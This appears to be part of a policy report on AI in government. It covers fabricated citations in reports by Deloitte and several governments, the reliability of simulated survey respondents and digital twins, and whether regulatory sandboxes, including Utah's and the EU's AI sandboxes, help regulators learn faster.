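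Letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* show how the errors probably got in. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and broke its own policy by not telling DEWR. DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte's chief executive apologised, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, according to a newspaper story copied by Media Dragon (2025), a blog. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that DEWR published a corrected report in October and corrected it again in February 2026.

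The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such scandals within three months. Its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, cost C$755,000 and came out in August 2025. In September Radio-Canada found at least 15 false citations in it, including one to a 2008 film that does not exist, as Price noted in *Canada* (2025). The government took the report off its website and hired a firm to check every reference. In October it promised a new version within weeks, but by late November it had delayed this to the new year, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*.

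The other report was Deloitte's plan for the province's health workforce, which cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November 2025, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte acknowledged the errors and stood by the plan. A resident complained to the accountants' regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* explains that Deloitte had done the work through a consulting company that the regulator does not oversee.

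In the US, the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's chronic illness came out in May 2025 with 522 citations. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, by the news site NOTUS, found that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. The White House called the problems formatting issues and did not confirm that anyone had used AI, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*. The administration removed the seven references, but NOTUS found new errors in the updated report.

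A similar problem arose a year later. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants had to promote "body literacy", an approach that teaches young people how a healthy body works. According to a statement filed in court, five of seven articles that HHS cited could not be found as cited, and two of those five seemed to be entirely made up. On 19 August, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a federal court in Washington blocked the new policy while the case continued. The judge called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He had several other reasons for the order, including vague requirements and poor explanations, so he might have blocked the policy even if the citations had been accurate.

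### Why reviewers missed them

Outsiders exposed the errors in all these cases. A reviewer can often spot a weak argument by reading it, but has to look up a reference to know whether it is real, because a false one also has an author, title, journal and year. A model can produce a reference in a second, while a person needs minutes to check it. Proving that a source does not exist can take longer, because the reference might be to a real source but have a misspelt name or the wrong year.

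Some errors also seem to have entered the reports late. Deloitte's staff in Australia used AI to finish the citations, and according to VOCM, a local broadcaster, the Education Accord's co-chairs blamed final editing and formatting. Experts who had approved an earlier draft would not have seen references added or changed afterwards. Formatting looks like safe work to give a model, and many organisations would not think to review a report again after it.

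### What a false reference can damage

Sometimes a false reference accompanies a sound conclusion. The Newfoundland health plan claimed that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which few people would dispute, but the article it cited apparently does not exist. In Australia, Deloitte based its main findings on examining the computer system, and RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) notes that both versions of Deloitte's report described undetected defects and poor documentation. The firm's insistence that the errors did not affect its findings is therefore plausible. But readers had less reason to trust the report, and DEWR had to spend weeks getting it corrected.

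A conclusion with no evidence behind it is a worse problem. The Newfoundland plan cited a study of nurses to support its claim that incentives to attract and keep staff save money in the longer term. Martha MacLeod, one of the study's supposed authors, told The Independent that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. The claim may be true, but a province short of nurses could spend a lot of money on incentives without knowing whether they save any.

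Officials can also reach an unsupported conclusion by misreading a real source. The US health report cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. One of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that it had not studied therapy. After the corrections, an HHS spokeswoman said the substance of the report was unchanged. Officials who keep a claim after its cited evidence turns out not to exist should cite better evidence if they have it, because otherwise the claim is unsupported.

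A false claim can also spread to later documents, because officials may cite a government report without checking its footnotes, and saved copies remain after a report is withdrawn. There is little direct evidence of this in policy. The closest example is the Education Accord, where some of the false references came from made-up examples in style guides, according to DigiconAsia's *Fake citations spark debate over Newfoundland education plan* (2025).

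False references are also becoming more common in the research that officials rely on. Among articles by researchers at Dutch universities, the share that cited at least one nonexistent work rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026, according to Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly*.

### Remedies so far

Newfoundland changed its contract templates ten days after the health plan story broke. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the government may audit or forbid it, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that Australia is introducing similar disclosure rules for consultants, and that its contracts will make clear that they remain fully responsible for their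 work whether or not they use AI. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia told The Canadian Press that they had no AI provisions in their procurement documents.

None of these governments has published evidence that disclosure reduces errors. A disclosure rule would have helped DEWR only if Deloitte's staff had followed it, and they had already ignored their firm's own rule. Disclosure by suppliers also doesn't address mistakes made inside government, where the Education Accord's errors seem to have originated.

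Automated checks have a better record of finding errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who built software to detect fabricated citations, flagged at least four in South Africa's policy, according to Techdirt. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, used software to check papers they had already accepted, and experts reviewed every warning. The organisers then rejected over 100 papers for citing nonexistent work (ACL, 2026). The ACL example shows that checks can catch errors before publication, but not how many they miss or whether the threat of rejection makes authors more careful.

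The software can look for a title in a database or test a web address. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes one method, in which the program searches for missing pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed. If there is none, the address is probably invented, though the archive may have missed the page. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

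Contract penalties give suppliers a reason to check their work, but Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of its Australian fee. The law firm HWL Ebsworth, in *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), suggests requiring work free of fabricated sources and rethinking caps on liability, which contracts often tie to the fee. The harm can exceed the fee, since a C$1.6 million health plan may influence far more spending. A large consultancy may worry more about losing future contracts than about penalties. In December 2025 Australia's finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

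Governments could also require a named person to sign off the references. Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) reports that South Africa's minister promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Punishing people afterwards is different from giving someone the job and the time to check beforehand. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology to DEWR that its staff had not followed the firm's review processes. A signature would have added little unless the person signing had looked up the sources.

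### How much time checking takes

The NOTUS reporters spent five days going through the 522 citations in the US health report, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. If the two reporters named on the story each worked eight hours a day, they averaged about nine minutes per citation.

Suppose AI saves an agency 100 hours on a report with 200 references. Of the three figures below, two minutes and 20 minutes are assumptions, and the middle one is an estimate of NOTUS's pace.

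| Check | Minutes per reference | Total hours | Share of saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists | 2 | 7 | 7% |
| Work at the NOTUS pace | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| Read enough to confirm the claim | 20 | 67 | 67% |

If checking took 30 minutes per reference, the agency would save no time. It would lose less of the savings if it already checked reports written by people, since only the additional checking would be due to AI. But an official who writes a report without AI has usually read the sources, so part of the 100 hours saved comes from skipping that reading, and checking the claims properly means doing much of it anyway.

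The agency could have software check that all 200 sources exist and have people read only the 40 behind its main recommendations. Reading those 40 at 20 minutes each would take about 13 hours, plus time to investigate the software's warnings. Some errors would remain in the background sections, but the agency would keep most of the time it had saved. Newfoundland's government had to check the Education Accord after publishing it and went more than three months without a corrected plan.

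## Simulated publics in policy analysis

Before a government changes a policy, it often surveys people, runs focus groups or opens a consultation. A language model can produce a thousand answers in an afternoon by responding as if it were a thousand different people. On familiar questions, the average of these answers is often close to the average among real people. But the simulated answers vary too little and are least reliable for minorities and new subjects, so they are a weak guide to how people would react to rules about AI.

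### How a simulation works

Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that schools may use only licensed AI tutors. Its analysts first assemble profiles that together match the population in age, sex, region and so on. A short profile gives a few demographic facts, for instance that someone is a 52-year-old woman who lives in a small town and votes conservative. A long profile might add the transcript of an interview with a real person, or that person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin.

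Analysts put one person's profile into a model's prompt, tell the model to answer as that person would, and ask whether she supports a proposed rule. They repeat this for every profile and add up the answers as in an ordinary poll. They can also ask for reasons or test ten versions of the rule.

Simulated publics appeal to agencies that need to move quickly. Recruiting focus groups, running the sessions and revising a draft afterwards can take months, according to GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, so agencies can test only a few versions. The PSC, a consultancy, suggests that governments could speed up consultations by creating composite respondents to represent industry, civil society and individual citizens.

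### The first studies

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the profiles of real people who had taken part in a long-running American election survey. They called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample". When they asked the model how each person had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, its answers had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the reported votes each time, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was an easy test because the profiles included party allegiance, and most American partisans vote for their own party.

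*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much longer profiles. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. Given a person's interview transcript, the model predicted 69% of that person's answers. People repeated 81% of their own answers, so the model matched their answers 85% as often as they did themselves. When the model was given only demographic facts, that figure was 71%.

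Those percentages look less impressive next to always choosing the most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time in a 2026 revision of the study that used a newer model. Simulations based on demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, and those based on interviews and earlier survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Demographic facts therefore closed about 5% of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and interviews and earlier survey answers closed about two-thirds. The interviews clearly helped, but an agency that has to interview a thousand people for two hours each saves time only if it can reuse the interviews for many later questions.

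### What later tests found

Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and twins built from demographic facts alone scored 0.746. The extra answers helped the model tell people apart, but on a typical question the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20.

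Peng and colleagues also calculated that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people. Adding more twins would not help much, because they all share the same model's mistakes. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. In a survey of real people, a sample ten times as large would cut the random error by about two-thirds.

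Park's results look better than Peng's partly because the two teams measured different things. Park and colleagues compared answers across many questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure without any information about the individual, by predicting the typical answer to each question, such as that most people value honesty and few trust strangers. Peng and colleagues compared people on each question, testing whether those with high scores had twins with high scores.

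How well a simulation matches a person also depends on the profile it is given. In the 2026 revision, simulations based on demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time. When Park and colleagues used interviews and survey answers, agreement with the real person rose to 73%, and agreement with the no-information simulation fell to 64%. Long profiles can therefore produce simulations that are closer to an individual.

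Many of the people who run these tests have money at stake. Morris and colleagues published theirs through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Simile, a company based on Park's research, recently raised $100 million. Gallup, a polling company working with Simile, reports that simulated answers came close enough to real ones to justify continuing, particularly on subjects the original interviews covered.

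Election results can be used to check both simulated and real polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 US Senate races in November 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. The simulations did somewhat worse on a question that pollsters ask constantly. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs large surveys, was more negative about simulating public opinion in general. Its September report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

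### The right average with the wrong spread

A simulation can get the average right and still mislead a government about how many people oppose a policy, because its answers may vary less than real people's. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the individual ratings varied less. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found the same problem outside politics, comparing 34 models on a task that asks people to list words. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none reproduced the full variety of human performance.

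Park and colleagues found that simulated answers to survey questions varied less than real people's answers. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real figure when the simulations used demographic facts, and 87% when they used interviews and survey answers.

To see what this does to a minority, suppose people rate the rule on AI tutors from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The real ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. Both simulations in the table get the average exactly right.

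| Source of the answers | Standard deviation | Against (below 50) | Strongly against (below 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20 | 31% | 6.7% |
| Simulation, long profiles | 17.4 | 28% | 4.2% |
| Simulation, short profiles | 14 | 24% | 1.6% |

With short profiles, the ministry would underestimate ordinary opposition by seven points, an error it might tolerate. But it would also miss three-quarters of the strong opponents, who are the most likely to protest, sue or refuse to comply. If the rule affected ten million people, the ministry would expect about 160,000 strong opponents and face about 670,000.

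Pew found that simulated respondents also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). In Park's study, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, but 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts. A legislator who relied on such a simulation might miss conservatives who support a rule and liberals who oppose it, and give up on a compromise that many of them would accept.

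### Small groups and small changes of wording

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports two problems with simulating members of a group, found in four models and a series of studies with 3,200 people. Models may portray a group as outsiders see it, because online text seldom states its author's identity. They also flatten the group, because training rewards likely answers over the group's less common views. A model that plays a blind person might, for example, talk about blindness in every answer. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problems if developers train them the same way.

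In an early Verasight test of how well models reproduced opinions of President Trump, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). A ministry would most like to simulate small groups, because they are expensive to survey, but it cannot trust the results without surveying those groups.

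Longer profiles reduce some of these errors. In Park's revision, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographic facts to 5.2 with interviews and survey answers. The groups differed by the same amount in how consistently people repeated their answers two weeks later, so the remaining gap may not come from the model.

The answers also depend on how analysts phrase the prompt and which model they use. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American policy opinions and found that the models' answers were severely sensitive to prompt wording. Bisbee and colleagues got significantly different results from the same prompt three months apart. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread in answers when given only demographic facts,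 while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 lost much more.

An official who disliked a simulated result could reword the prompt twenty times in an hour and report only the version that supported the policy. Question wording affects real surveys too, but repeating a real survey costs money, and other people usually know about it. Agencies could make selective reporting harder by publishing the prompt and the model version before they run the simulation.

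### Why new technology is the hardest case

A model can draw only on opinions people have already expressed, either in its training text or in the profiles it is given. Park's interviews contained explicit answers to about 10% of the survey questions and some basis for inferring answers to about another 40%. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general knowledge about people. That can work for questions that researchers have asked for decades, but no such record exists for a new technology.

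The best direct evidence comes from Morris and colleagues. A simulation system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer models or giving them live news did not help.

Parents' answers to a question about AI tutors would be hard to simulate. Many parents have never used one. Their views may depend on an accident that has not happened yet, or on which party supports the rule. Some have no view, and a survey should record that, but the models in Verasight's early test almost never answered "don't know". A model might answer by analogy with calculators or social media, which could be a reasonable guess, but the ministry could not tell whether parents see AI tutors that way.

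*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), by Argyle and several of her original co-authors, urges researchers to check whether a model's output supports conclusions about real people. To check a simulation against real answers to a new question, the ministry has to put that question to real people, and then it no longer needs the simulation. It can check the simulation on older questions instead, but the THESEUS results show that success there is a poor guide to new ones. This is a problem for the pacing rule, because the faster AI changes, the less past opinion helps predict what people will think of it.

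If the model came from a company that the ministry's rules would bind, people who disagreed with the result would also have a reason to distrust it.

### Rehearsing an announcement in Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses simulated people for a more modest purpose, to test draft announcements before the public sees them. An official pastes a draft into its app, Echo, and several AI personas respond as different kinds of Singaporean might. GovTech bases the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so officials can trace the personas' reactions to opinions that participants expressed.

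To illustrate the problem, GovTech cites a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days. Echo examines images as well as text, and might have caught the problem.

In a trial, GovTech gave Echo a sample announcement of a S$2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers raise low wages. A small-business owner persona complained about costs and regulation, as employers had in earlier focus groups. Another persona, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Officials could answer the business owner's complaint by explaining the scheme more clearly, but the intellectual's question was about the policy itself.

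The case for simulation is strongest when officials are looking for objections, because they do not need to know how many people hold them. A good objection is useful even if the persona that raised it is unrealistic, and officials can dismiss a bad one in a few minutes. Simulated respondents can also reveal that a survey question is confusing before the government pays to ask it. GovTech tells officials to treat the output as hypotheses and to use it to prepare for focus groups, not to replace them.

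The risk is that the personas will miss objections that real people would raise. Because models understate the range of views within minority groups, the missing objections are likely to be the ones officials know least about, and a simulation that produces no objections could falsely reassure them. GovTech could measure this by running drafts through Echo, holding the focus groups as usual and counting how many of the participants' objections Echo had already produced. Under deadline pressure, an official who has already read responses from a dozen personas may also find it easier to skip the real focus groups.

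Organisations disagree about whether governments should make more use of simulated publics. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes growing official interest in predicting reactions to zoning reforms and climate laws. Verian, a social research firm, sees only a very limited role for simulated samples and warns that relying on them for policy would damage the integrity of public-sector research.

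### A mediator between real people

AI can also help real people reach agreement. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Tessler and colleagues tested a system designed to help small groups find common ground on political and social questions. Each member writes an opinion. A language model then drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts which draft the members will like best. The members criticise that draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many changed their views during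 the process. Division fell in groups that used the system, but not in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

The Habermas Machine uses simulation on a small scale to predict what each group will approve, but the participants see the prediction within minutes and can reject it. In a fully simulated public, a wrong guess about someone's opinion is counted in the result without that person ever knowing.

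This method saves less time, because an agency still has to recruit people and wait for them to write. It also leaves out much of what happens when people meet. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation, and participants who only exchange text with a machine have little chance to form any. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work exists on such tools. People also agree more easily on a statement in an experiment than on a law that will cost some of them money.

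### Whether a simulation can count as participation

Better models might remove most of the errors described so far, but they would not remove the objection that nobody took part. When a ministry consults people, it learns what they think and they learn about the proposal. They may change their minds, or be more willing to accept a decision they dislike because someone heard their case. A simulation only informs the ministry. Suppose a perfect model predicted that 70% of parents would support the tutoring rule after a weekend of discussion. The prediction would be useful, but no parent would have had the discussion, and those who oppose the rule today would still oppose it.

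Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of a poll is to ask real people. Its own surveys use no simulated opinion, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026).

Defenders of simulation can reply that ordinary polls also leave nearly everyone out. A survey of 1,000 people in a country of 50 million excludes 99.998% of the population, who never agreed to let the 1,000 speak for them. Consultations are open to all, but the people who respond are often organised, well informed or angry. A simulation based on a balanced sample might reflect the population better than a consultation.

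That is a good reason to use simulations as one source of evidence, but simulating people does not let them participate. Everyone in a poll chose to answer, and any of the 50 million might have been picked. Someone who responds to a consultation can complain that the government misread their response. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes that when governments use AI to listen to the public, people should be able to trace the results back to what was said and contest how the government represents them. Echo's transcripts partly meet the first requirement. The second is much harder, because a persona representing "rural parents" corresponds to no particular parent, and real rural parents may not know it exists.

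The objection is weaker when the alternative is to ask nobody. A ministry with two days to respond to a dangerous AI system cannot hold a consultation, but a simulation may reveal problems that a few officials would overlook. The ministry should then publish the result as its own forecast, as it would an economist's estimate, and consult real people once the emergency has passed.

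## Whether regulatory sandboxes shorten the time regulators need to learn

Simulated publics are least reliable on products that nobody has used yet. In a regulatory sandbox, a limited number of real customers use such a product while a regulator watches. Supporters claim that sandboxes get firms to market sooner and help regulators learn sooner. The pacing rule depends on regulators learning sooner, for which there is much less evidence. Economists have shown that a sandbox helped British firms raise money. Nobody seems to have measured whether regulators with a sandbox write good rules sooner than those without one.

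### From application to exit

Most sandboxes so far have tested financial products. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, took the first applications for its sandbox in 2016. By 2020, 57 countries had announced 73 sandboxes for financial technology, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020).

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) divides the FCA's process into application, selection, testing and exit. An applicant must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers, needs a live test and is ready for one. By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applicants, or 27%, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*.

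Each firm admitted to the sandbox has a case officer, who helps design the test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists the legal tools available. A restricted authorisation, the most common, lets an unlicensed firm do regulated business on a small scale. The FCA can also waive a rule, advise the firm on how the rules apply to it, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action.

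The test usually lasts about six months, with a cap on the number of customers and safeguards suited to the product. For example, a qualified adviser might check the advice a program gives to savers. Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test at any time without harming customers, and one firm used its plan when too few people signed up. At the end, the firm reports its results to the FCA. It can then apply for a full licence, change the product or abandon it.

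A firm in a sandbox normally has to compensate customers who lose money. The FCA made firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies guarantee full refunds. Even if a regulator promises not to enforce a rule, customers can still sue. Similarly, the EU's AI Act keeps firms in its sandboxes liable for damage to other people, but they avoid fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. A start-up with no money can't compensate its customers, so some regulators require firms to show that they could cover losses.

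### What British firms gained

The FCA decided licence applications from insurance intermediaries and payment firms in its sandbox in about 60% of the usual time, according to its report *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). That figure leaves out the weeks of help that firms received before they applied. If an ordinary decision takes 25 weeks, a sandbox firm would wait 15 weeks, but ten weeks of earlier help would cancel the gain. The samples were also small. But sandbox firms tend to have more complicated businesses, so their applications might have taken longer than usual without the sandbox.

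Of the 24 companies that tested products in the first group, 76% were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had rejected. But the FCA had picked the firms that seemed better prepared, so they might have survived anyway. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how they would have done without its help.

Cornelli and colleagues deal with this problem better. The FCA admitted firms in groups about six months apart, so the economists could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that had passed the same selection but would enter later. Among 56 firms, those that had entered raised about 15% more money over the next two years, or roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. A comparison with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the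 same result. The effect was strongest in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

The effect was larger for small, young firms, and firms attracted more first-time and foreign investors after entering the sandbox. These investors know least about a firm, so the FCA's decision to admit it probably reassured them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance from a case officer. A revised version of the paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and to patent inventions. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs that other financial technology firms benefited too.

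All of these results are about firms. A firm could raise $700,000 because it was in the sandbox, even if the FCA learned nothing that would change a rule. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that little empirical research exists on whether sandboxes work.

### How long it took to get from a trial to a rule

In a survey reported by the World Bank, about half of regulators said live tests had led them to change regulations. About 85% said their sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable. These are regulators' opinions of their own sandboxes, and the survey doesn't show how long the changes took or whether they would have happened anyway.

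The timing is documented in a few cases. Malaysia's central bank used its sandbox to find out whether firms could safely check customers' identities online instead of in person. One participant, the money-transfer firm MoneyMatch, used video calls and facial recognition. It left the sandbox in June 2019, and the central bank published draft rules that December. The six months between these events is quick, but it excludes the test itself and the time needed to turn a draft into final rules.

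The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first group of firms in its sandbox in November 2016. Many used distributed ledgers, the shared databases on which cryptocurrencies run. The FCA says its work with such firms informed its guidance on which cryptoassets its rules cover. It published a draft of that guidance in January 2019, 26 months after the announcement. By then the FCA had also consulted the industry about distributed ledgers and joined a task force with the Treasury and the Bank of England, so it is unclear how much the sandbox contributed.

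Dubai's financial regulator tried to save time by studying Sarwa, an online investment adviser, and writing the rules for it while the firm tested its service under a restricted licence. Kenya's markets regulator can let a firm keep operating after its test until new rules are ready, which spares the firm a wait but doesn't produce the rules any sooner.

Some policymakers told the World Bank that talking openly with firms did more to change their rules than testing did. An office that answers firms' questions can provide those conversations at lower cost than a sandbox. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of the applications it received ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without a sandbox. A live test is worth the extra expense when only real use can answer a question, such as whether fraudsters can fool an online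 identity check.

### Utah's chatbot law

Utah went from its first AI sandbox agreement to a new law in under four months. The state set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in summer 2024. The office chooses topics to study and can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which give companies temporary relief from some rules. It soon began asking health providers, mental health companies and start-ups how the state should oversee AI in mental health care, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*.

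On 2 December 2024 the office announced its first agreement, with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers (TechBuzz News, 2024). Such agreements can include compensation for users, time to correct violations and limits on fines, according to the National Law Review. In March 2025, Utah enacted a law on mental health chatbots.

*Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* requires chatbots to make certain disclosures, restricts how they use personal information, and creates a legal presumption in favour of suppliers that adopt and follow specified policies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the office's discussions and the ElizaChat agreement both helped shape the law.

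Legislators acted so soon after ElizaChat's trial was agreed that they could have seen very few results from it. They may have learned more from the negotiation, in which officials had to decide what to require of such an app, including data privacy and adult supervision in sensitive situations. Utah is therefore good evidence that a small expert office can help a legislature act quickly on a narrow subject, but weak evidence that live trials can. It is also unclear whether the law, though passed quickly, has made chatbots safer.

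The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* now also lets the office and the relevant agency sign a "joint interpretation agreement," which clarifies how an existing law applies to a company's AI without granting a waiver. Many companies may need only that clarification.

### Sandboxes that changed no rules

Australia's securities regulator opened a sandbox in December 2016 that eligible companies could enter just by notifying it. Only one start-up used it in the first seven months, so the regulator could learn very little. The government then proposed changing the sandbox's own rules, extending the exemption from 12 months to 24 and covering more kinds of product. Some other countries opened sandboxes, found that no firm was ready to test anything, and closed them.

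A regulator can also learn that a rule should stay as it is, so counting new rules would miss some of what regulators learn. Upstart, an American lending company, used machine learning and unusual data, such as applicants' education, to decide who should get a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau worried that this might discriminate against some borrowers. In tests, Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional models did, at interest rates 16% lower. According to the World Bank, the tests eased the bureau's worries. The bureau gave Upstart a letter saying it did not intend to take action under the fair lending law, and the law remained unchanged.

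Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox and decided against one. One reason was that passing a law there is slow and uncertain, so a firm might finish a successful test and still have no legal way to operate. A sandbox would have let the central bank learn sooner, but the slowest step was legislation, which the bank had no power to pass itself.

### AI sandboxes at the end of 2026

Few AI sandboxes have produced results so far. The main schemes and proposals differ widely in how long they would relax rules.

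| Scheme | Status | Duration | What it relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every member state must have one by 2 August 2027 | Depends on the project, with extensions possible | Fines under the Act, for firms that follow the plan and guidance |
| Texas | In law since 1 January 2026 | Up to 36 months | State licences and registration |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Proposal | No binding term yet | Selected rules, under supervision |
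| US SANDBOX Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Two years, extendable to ten | Federal regulations that a company asks to modify or waive |

*MARLA* (2026) points out that "evidence-based regulatory learning" is one of the official purposes of the AI Act's sandboxes. The Act gave EU countries until 2 August 2026 to open one, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's rules for high-risk AI in areas such as employment and education start on 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore have four months to learn from it before those rules start. Among the 45 financial sandboxes for which the World Bank had data, the most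 common testing period was a year.

Applicants to the Texas sandbox must describe their system, its benefits and risks, and how they would reduce the risks, according to DLA Piper (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) puts the state's information technology department in charge of the sandbox, in consultation with a new AI council. The state had not yet appointed the council when Government Technology reported on the sandbox.

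The British government's proposal is broader. It would let companies deploy AI products that current regulation hinders, in any part of the economy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025). The government asked for evidence between October 2025 and January 2026. In June a minister said the responses would inform further work on the policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

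In the US, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed sandboxes, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Companies would apply to a White House office to have federal rules that hold them back modified or waived, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The programme would end after 12 years. Cruz chairs the committee that received the bill, but Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no action since the day he introduced it. Like the frontier AI bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

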